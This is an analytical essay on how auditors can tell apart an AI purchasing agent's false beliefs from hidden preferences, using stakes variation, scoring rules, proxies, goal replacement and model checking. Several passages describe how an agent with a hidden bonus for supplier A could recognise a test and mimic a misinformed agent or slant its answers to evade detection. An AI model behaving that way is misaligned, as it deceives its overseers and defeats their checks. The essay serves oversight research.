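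Rajcic and Søgaard also object to attempts to find goals inside a system. Different networks, or different parts of one network, might pursue the same goal in different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend on things outside the system. For example, a mouse could be looking for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. This second objection applies to the maze network, since a channel that tracks cheese in these mazes might do so by tracking a feature that only cheese has there.

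Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

The experiment only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. Sorting data points into two groups is hardly pursuing a goal, and the classifiers saw only raw weights, which can differ greatly between networks that do the same thing. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers might be at fault, though they doubt it. Mini and colleagues studied activations in a single network and found something that tracked the cheese. Editing it changed the network's route, so it was part of the network and not just a product of how an observer described it, whether or not it counts as a goal.

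The argument about description is stronger, and it applies to the boundary between goals and beliefs as well as to goals. The edited maze network can be described as "it wants cheese and is wrong about where the cheese is" or as "it wants to reach that square". Experiments can still rule out some descriptions. The second doesn't explain why the network sometimes ignores the square, and a list of 46 habits doesn't explain why the hidden-objective model exploited five more biases. But if two descriptions predict the same behavior under every test and edit anyone can carry out, choosing between them may be a matter of convenience.

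Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents than try to identify the systems' goals. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. Simulations would avoid the argument over what to call a goal, but they need assumptions too. Someone has to choose situations that resemble future use, and a capable agent may notice that it is in a simulation.

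## How goals and beliefs could be checked together

A customer who can't interpret an agent's internals can still set up choices where a false belief and a hidden preference lead to different actions. The simplest way to do this is to change how much depends on the belief.

### Varying the stakes

Suppose an auditor sets the cost of a failed delivery to 0, so that B's reliability no longer matters. The misinformed agent counts B at 80 and A at 100, and buys from B. The agent with a hidden preference for A, worth 25, counts A at 75 and still buys from A. If a failure costs 200 instead, the misinformed agent counts B at 140 and the agent with the hidden preference counts B at 90. Both then buy from A, so the auditor can't tell them apart by their choices.

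In general, a belief about an event affects a choice in proportion to how much depends on the event, while a liking for A adds the same amount whatever a failure costs. Let *p* be the agent's probability that B will fail, *L* the loss from a failure, and *h* the hidden bonus for A. The largest premium over B's price that the agent will pay to buy from A is

premium = *h* + *p* · *L*

The auditor can find this premium by raising A's price until the agent switches to B. Doing this at two different failure costs gives two equations, which the auditor can solve for *p* and *h*.

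| Agent | Premium if a failure costs 0 | Premium if a failure costs 100 | What the auditor infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed, wants low cost | 0 | 5 | 5% failure rate, no bonus |
| Misinformed, wants low cost | 0 | 30 | 30% failure rate, no bonus |
| Well informed, favours A | 25 | 30 | 5% failure rate, bonus of 25 |
| Suspects B of causing untraceable losses | 25 | 30 | 5% failure rate, bonus of 25 |
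| Multiplies utility by 57/7 if B would fail | 0 | 30 | 30% failure rate, no bonus |

The auditor mistakes the suspicious agent's false belief for a preference, because the loss the agent fears doesn't change with the cost of a failed delivery. The auditor also mistakes the strange goal of the agent that multiplies its utility for a false belief. Varying the stakes therefore works only if the auditor knows which event the belief concerns and can assume that money matters equally whether or not that event happens.

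Levine describes a related method for an agent whose utility function is known. A hidden variable determines which of two treatments works, and the experimenter sets it to 1 with probability α. The agent switches treatments at the value of α where it expects both to do equally well, so the experimenter can use that value to infer what the agent believes about their effects. The auditor of a purchasing agent could announce that a perfectly reliable courier will take over B's delivery with probability α. If a failure costs 100, the misinformed agent expects B to cost 80 + 30(1 − α), so it switches to B once α exceeds one third. The agent that favours A never switches, just as it stayed with A when B could prove that it would deliver.

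An agent that recognises the test can defeat it. When failures cost nothing, the agent that favours A gives up only 5 by its own reckoning if it buys from B, and doing so avoids exposure. It can even pass for the misinformed agent by buying from B when failures cost nothing and from A at the usual stakes. The auditor would then attribute its orders to an honest mistake, and the agent would have acted against its preference only in a situation that rarely arises.

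The auditor would do better to use stakes that already vary in ordinary business. A firm orders stationery, which can arrive late with little harm, as well as parts that production can't continue without. The agent could hide its preference from someone comparing its past choices across these orders only by not acting on it in every low-stakes order. The comparison is less conclusive than an experiment, since B might really be worse at delivering stationery.

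The agent also has to believe what it is told about the stakes. If the auditor says that failures cost nothing, but the misinformed agent suspects that a failure still costs 100, it will keep buying from A and will look as if it favours A.

### Rewarding honest answers

One could also ask the agent how likely B is to fail and give it a reason to answer truthfully. A scoring rule pays for an answer according to what happens later. Under the quadratic scoring rule, an agent that reports a probability *r* of failure receives 1 − (1 − *r*)² if B fails and 1 − *r*² if B delivers. If the agent's real probability is *p*, it expects

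*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

The report affects only the last term, so the agent does best by reporting *r* = *p*. An agent that thinks B fails 5% of the time expects 0.9525 if it reports 5% and 0.89 if it reports 30%.

This reasoning fails if the agent cares what the firm does with the answer. Suppose the firm buys from A whenever the reported rate is above 20%, and pays the agent 100 times its score. The agent that favours A loses 100 × 0.15² = 2.25 by reporting just over 20% instead of 5%, but it moves the order from B to A, which it values at 10. The firm would have to pay more than 444 times the score to make honesty the better choice, on an order worth about 100. The firm could instead ask about an order it has already placed, although the agent may still expect its answer to affect later orders.

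Asking later doesn't help if the agent has a stake in the delivery. The agent that multiplies its utility by 57/7 in worlds where B would fail also multiplies the scoring payment there, so its best report is 30% even though it knows that B fails 5% of the time. A risk-averse agent that would lose money elsewhere if B failed can also overstate the risk of failure, to use the scoring payment as insurance.

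For a program, the reward must also count toward its goal, so the auditor has to know part of that goal before relying on the answers. A sincere answer can still be biased, so the auditor would have to compare it with B's record.

Researchers can look for a language model's beliefs in its activations as well as ask about them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does both for agents in a grid world with a key and a door. Its probes estimate the agent's beliefs about its location, whether it has the key, and the state of the door. The researchers also ask the model about these things, but they leave out its answers when measuring the gap between the agent's beliefs and its actions, because the answers come from separate runs. A probe doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to answer, but researchers have to train it on examples with known answers, and those are easier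 to collect for a key than for an agent's private estimate of a supplier.

### Asking about a proxy

In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) shows how to measure what someone believes about an event they have a stake in by asking about something they have no stake in. In his example, a variation on Aumann's, a man is paralysed, and an observer wants to know how likely the man's wife thinks he is to recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money mattered equally to her either way, this would mean she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But she would enjoy the money much more if he recovered.

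Suppose the husband enters a trial that gives half of its patients a new drug and the other half a placebo. The observer asks the wife how likely it is that he received the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he stays paralysed. A scoring rule works for these questions because she is paid for her answer about recovery only if he recovers, so the value she places on money in that case scales the payment for every possible answer by the same factor.

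Suppose she answers 80% and 40%. Her overall probability that he received the drug is 50%, because she knows how the trial works. If *x* is the chance of recovery she gives him in the trial, then 0.8*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.5, so *x* is 25%. This determines all four combinations:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The placebo doesn't change his chances, so her belief without the trial is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. Together with her insurance choice, this implies money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

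The trial is a suitable proxy because it meets four conditions. The wife doesn't care which treatment her husband had once she knows whether he has recovered. One of the treatments leaves her original belief unchanged. She accepts the stated 50% chance. And she thinks the drug affects recovery, since otherwise her two answers would be the same and the equation would have no unique solution. Choices can sometimes refute the first three conditions but never confirm them.

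A coin toss could decide whether the purchasing agent's firm pays for a better courier, which the agent believes would halve B's failure rate. The auditor asks how likely it is that the firm paid for the courier if B fails, and how likely it is if B delivers. The misinformed agent answers 33.3% and 54.8%, while the agent that multiplies its utility answers 33.3% and 50.6%. From these answers, the auditor can calculate that the first agent believes B's failure rate is 30% and the second believes it is 5%. This distinguishes two agents that look the same when the auditor varies the stakes. However, the calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the second agent rounded 50.6% to 51%, the auditor would infer a failure rate of about 7.5% instead of 5%.

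An auditor can also use the method when nobody can influence the event. In an earlier version, described in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) imagines telling the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are worthless. Her belief assuming the doctor is a charlatan is the same as her belief with no diagnosis. The calculation assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule, though Tsakas suggests that extra data could correct for someone who doesn't.

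The proxy removes the effect of an agent's stake in the event, but it does not remove any reason the agent has to mislead the listener. If the agent that favours A knows what the questions are for, it can work out how the misinformed agent would answer and give the same answers.

### Changing the goal to reveal the beliefs

An auditor who can replace an agent's goal can use new goals to find out what it believes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at enough goals reveals, through its choices, how its environment works. This theorem requires the agent to cope with many changes of goal, rather than many changes to its environment as in the earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt.

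In the proof, the agent makes a series of choices between two targets. Suppose it has to place 100 orders with B, and its first move commits it to getting either at most *r* failures or more than *r*. The auditor repeats this for each *r* from 0 to 99. An agent that thinks B fails 5% of the time switches to the "at most" target when *r* reaches 5, and one that thinks B fails 30% of the time switches when *r* reaches 30. So the point where the agent switches gives its estimate of the failure rate.

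The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many situations, that the agent can get from any of them to any other, that the rules never change, and that the agent sees everything relevant. The agent must not choose at random. For every goal with up to *n* successive steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some result of an action, the estimate from the agent's choices is then off by at most

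√[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

A goal covering 100 orders has 201 steps, one for the first move and two for each order. With δ at 0.1 and a true failure rate of 5%, the error is at most 2.3 percentage points, small enough to tell 5% from 30%. With ten orders, the error could be as much as 7.3 points. Rare events are harder to estimate. For an event that happens once in 1,000 orders, the bound with 201 steps is about 0.33 points, more than three times the event's probability.

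Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not reveal any of these probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely. An auditor who varies prices can still learn a probability from a single order, because the price provides a scale for measuring it. Goals that the agent either achieves or misses have no such scale, so the repeated trials have to provide one.

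#### Whose model the choices reveal

The theorem recovers the truth about the environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. Competence here means success in the real world, and the misinformed agent isn't competent. When *r* is 15, the agent aims for more than 15 failures in 100 orders, which has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance.

Richens and colleagues therefore give a second version. If an agent nearly always chooses the best action according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether it is true or false. Auditors need this version. If they can replace an agent's goals, they can check one of its beliefs by temporarily installing goals whose best pursuit depends only on that belief. But if the agent keeps some of its old preferences, or pretends to accept the new goals, the auditors will mistake the effects for beliefs.

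Bad planning causes a similar confusion. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if an agent clearly falls short on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behavior would count as competent. An observer who sees only the behavior can't tell whether the agent planned badly with true beliefs or well with false ones.

Lu and colleagues also doubt that real agents are competent at every goal. They prove that any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and current situation must do arbitrarily badly at some sufficiently long goal. They propose certifying one step of the environment at a time, such as what happens after an order goes to B, using goals whose success depends only on that step. For a failure rate of 5%, *n* = 100 and δ = 0.1, their error bound is 1.2 points, compared with 3.3 under the original theorem.

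A test of this method used a maze with 625 squares. When a key and a door were in places where the agent's knowledge had passed certification, it reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When a pen and paper were in places where its knowledge had failed, it often went round in circles. But to certify a step, the auditor must already know its true probability or have a good estimate. The method can confirm that an agent's belief about B matches B's record, but it still needs that record.

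*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The randomness makes the estimate of an agent's beliefs less precise but still useful. In the example with 100 orders, the bound rises from 2.3 to about 4.3 points.

### Predicting choices under new conditions

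Many customers can't change the agent's goal and have only records of its ordinary work. Bellot and colleagues derive what an observer can infer from such records about an agent's choices when conditions change. They assume that the agent knows the effects of its actions under the old conditions and that the observer knows the agent's goal.

In their medical example, a second drug fixes patients' blood pressure at some level *z*. Some patients already had that blood pressure without the drug, and the system's beliefs about them match the records. It might believe anything about how the other patients would respond at level *z*. So an observer can be sure that the system will prefer treatment 1 to treatment 0 only if

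P₁(*z*, cured) + P₀(*z*, not cured) > 1

Here P₁(*z*, cured) is the share of all patients on treatment 1 who have blood pressure *z* and recover, and P₀(*z*, not cured) is the share of those on treatment 0 who have that blood pressure and don't recover. In the example, only 40% of patients have that blood pressure, so the two shares can't add up to more than 0.8, whatever the treatments do. They add up to 0.6. If 90% of patients had it, and treatment 1 cured 80% of them while treatment 0 cured 20%, the sum would be 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44, and the observer could rule out treatment 0.

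More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the new condition occurred too rarely under the old ones. If B's depot is on strike one month in ten, we can't tell from a purchasing agent's past orders what it would do if someone imposed a permanent strike. Records from other environments can narrow the possibilities. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will change, no record of its past behavior rules out any choice.

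The observer can relax the assumption about the goal a little and still draw conclusions, though weaker ones. For example, the system might pursue its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure shows a patient to be healthy. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's idea of health relates to the doctors' measure, the records don't restrict the system's choices at all.

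Some beliefs can't be inferred from records of a system's conduct. Bellot and colleagues consider whether a system believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. They prove that any observed behaviour is compatible with both the belief that a decision is perfectly fair and the belief that it is very unfair.

### Proving what an agent will choose

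For some programs, an auditor can replace tests with a proof. Louise Dennis and colleagues work with agents whose beliefs, goals and plans are represented explicitly in the program. They use a model checker, a tool that explores every path a program could take, to verify that the agent never chooses an option it believes is unsafe.

A purchasing agent might hold three yes-or-no beliefs about each of four suppliers: whether the supplier is reliable, is cheap and has stock. That makes 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of beliefs. The checker can run the decision rule on all of them and confirm that the agent never orders from a supplier it believes is unreliable when it believes a reliable one has stock. It could also check that the agent always picks the cheaper of two suppliers it considers equally good. An agent with a hidden bonus for supplier A would fail the second check, and the checker would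 report the combination of beliefs that exposed the bonus.

The proof is about what the agent does given its beliefs, so it holds whether or not those beliefs are true. The misinformed agent passes because it avoids a supplier it believes is unreliable. Levine's pizza drone could also pass, if it never lands anywhere it believes is a road. Extending the proof to cover what actually happens would be hard, because that would require a correct mathematical model of suppliers, weather and traffic.

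A conditional proof is still useful. If it shows that the agent will act properly on any beliefs it may have, the auditor only has to check the beliefs. The agent also can't affect a proof by behaving differently, as it could with a test. But the method needs a program whose beliefs are reliably labelled, and a trained network has no such labels. If the program records any supplier that pays a partnership fee as reliable, the proof will still succeed and the agent will still favour A.

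### Supplying the beliefs from outside

If only an agent's beliefs remain in doubt, customers could stop relying on the vendor for them. An independent organisation would maintain a world model, test it separately, and require each agent either to plan with it or to submit plans to be checked against it.

Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" combine a world model, a statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether a plan keeps to those outcomes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and could estimate how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm. It resembles Armstrong's Oracle, but other systems would consult it as a safeguard. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

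The main practical difficulty is getting a good enough model of the world. Richens and colleagues expect that AI systems that learn to act without an explicit model may become capable faster than people learn to model the world they act in. Lu and colleagues note that existing verification methods typically need either a known model or cautious limits on what might happen, so they give no guarantee in unfamiliar surroundings. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the world model from a capable agent, since their theorem implies that its behavior contains one. That would help when an agent is competent but hard to interpret, but if the vendor has slanted the agent's beliefs, the extracted model would be slanted too.

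A purchasing agent could work with a much smaller model. An independent firm could publish failure rates for all suppliers, and every customer's agent would have to use them. The auditor could then test an agent's goal by changing its beliefs. A cost-minimiser buys from B when given a failure rate of 5% for B, and from A when given 30%. An agent that favours A buys from A both times, as does one that ignores the published rates and relies on its own mistaken ones. The test catches both agents, but it doesn't show which fault an agent has.

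However, the customer now has to trust the published rates. Supplier A could bribe one firm instead of many vendors, and a single mistake would affect every customer. The rates also can't cover everything an agent has beliefs about, such as whether anyone is watching it.

A forecaster is easier to check than a purchasing agent because it places no orders, many customers can compare its forecasts with what happens, and a scoring rule works well if the forecaster has no stake in which supplier is chosen. But like a purchasing agent, it learns nothing about suppliers that nobody orders from, so someone would have to pay for trial orders from the suppliers it advises against.
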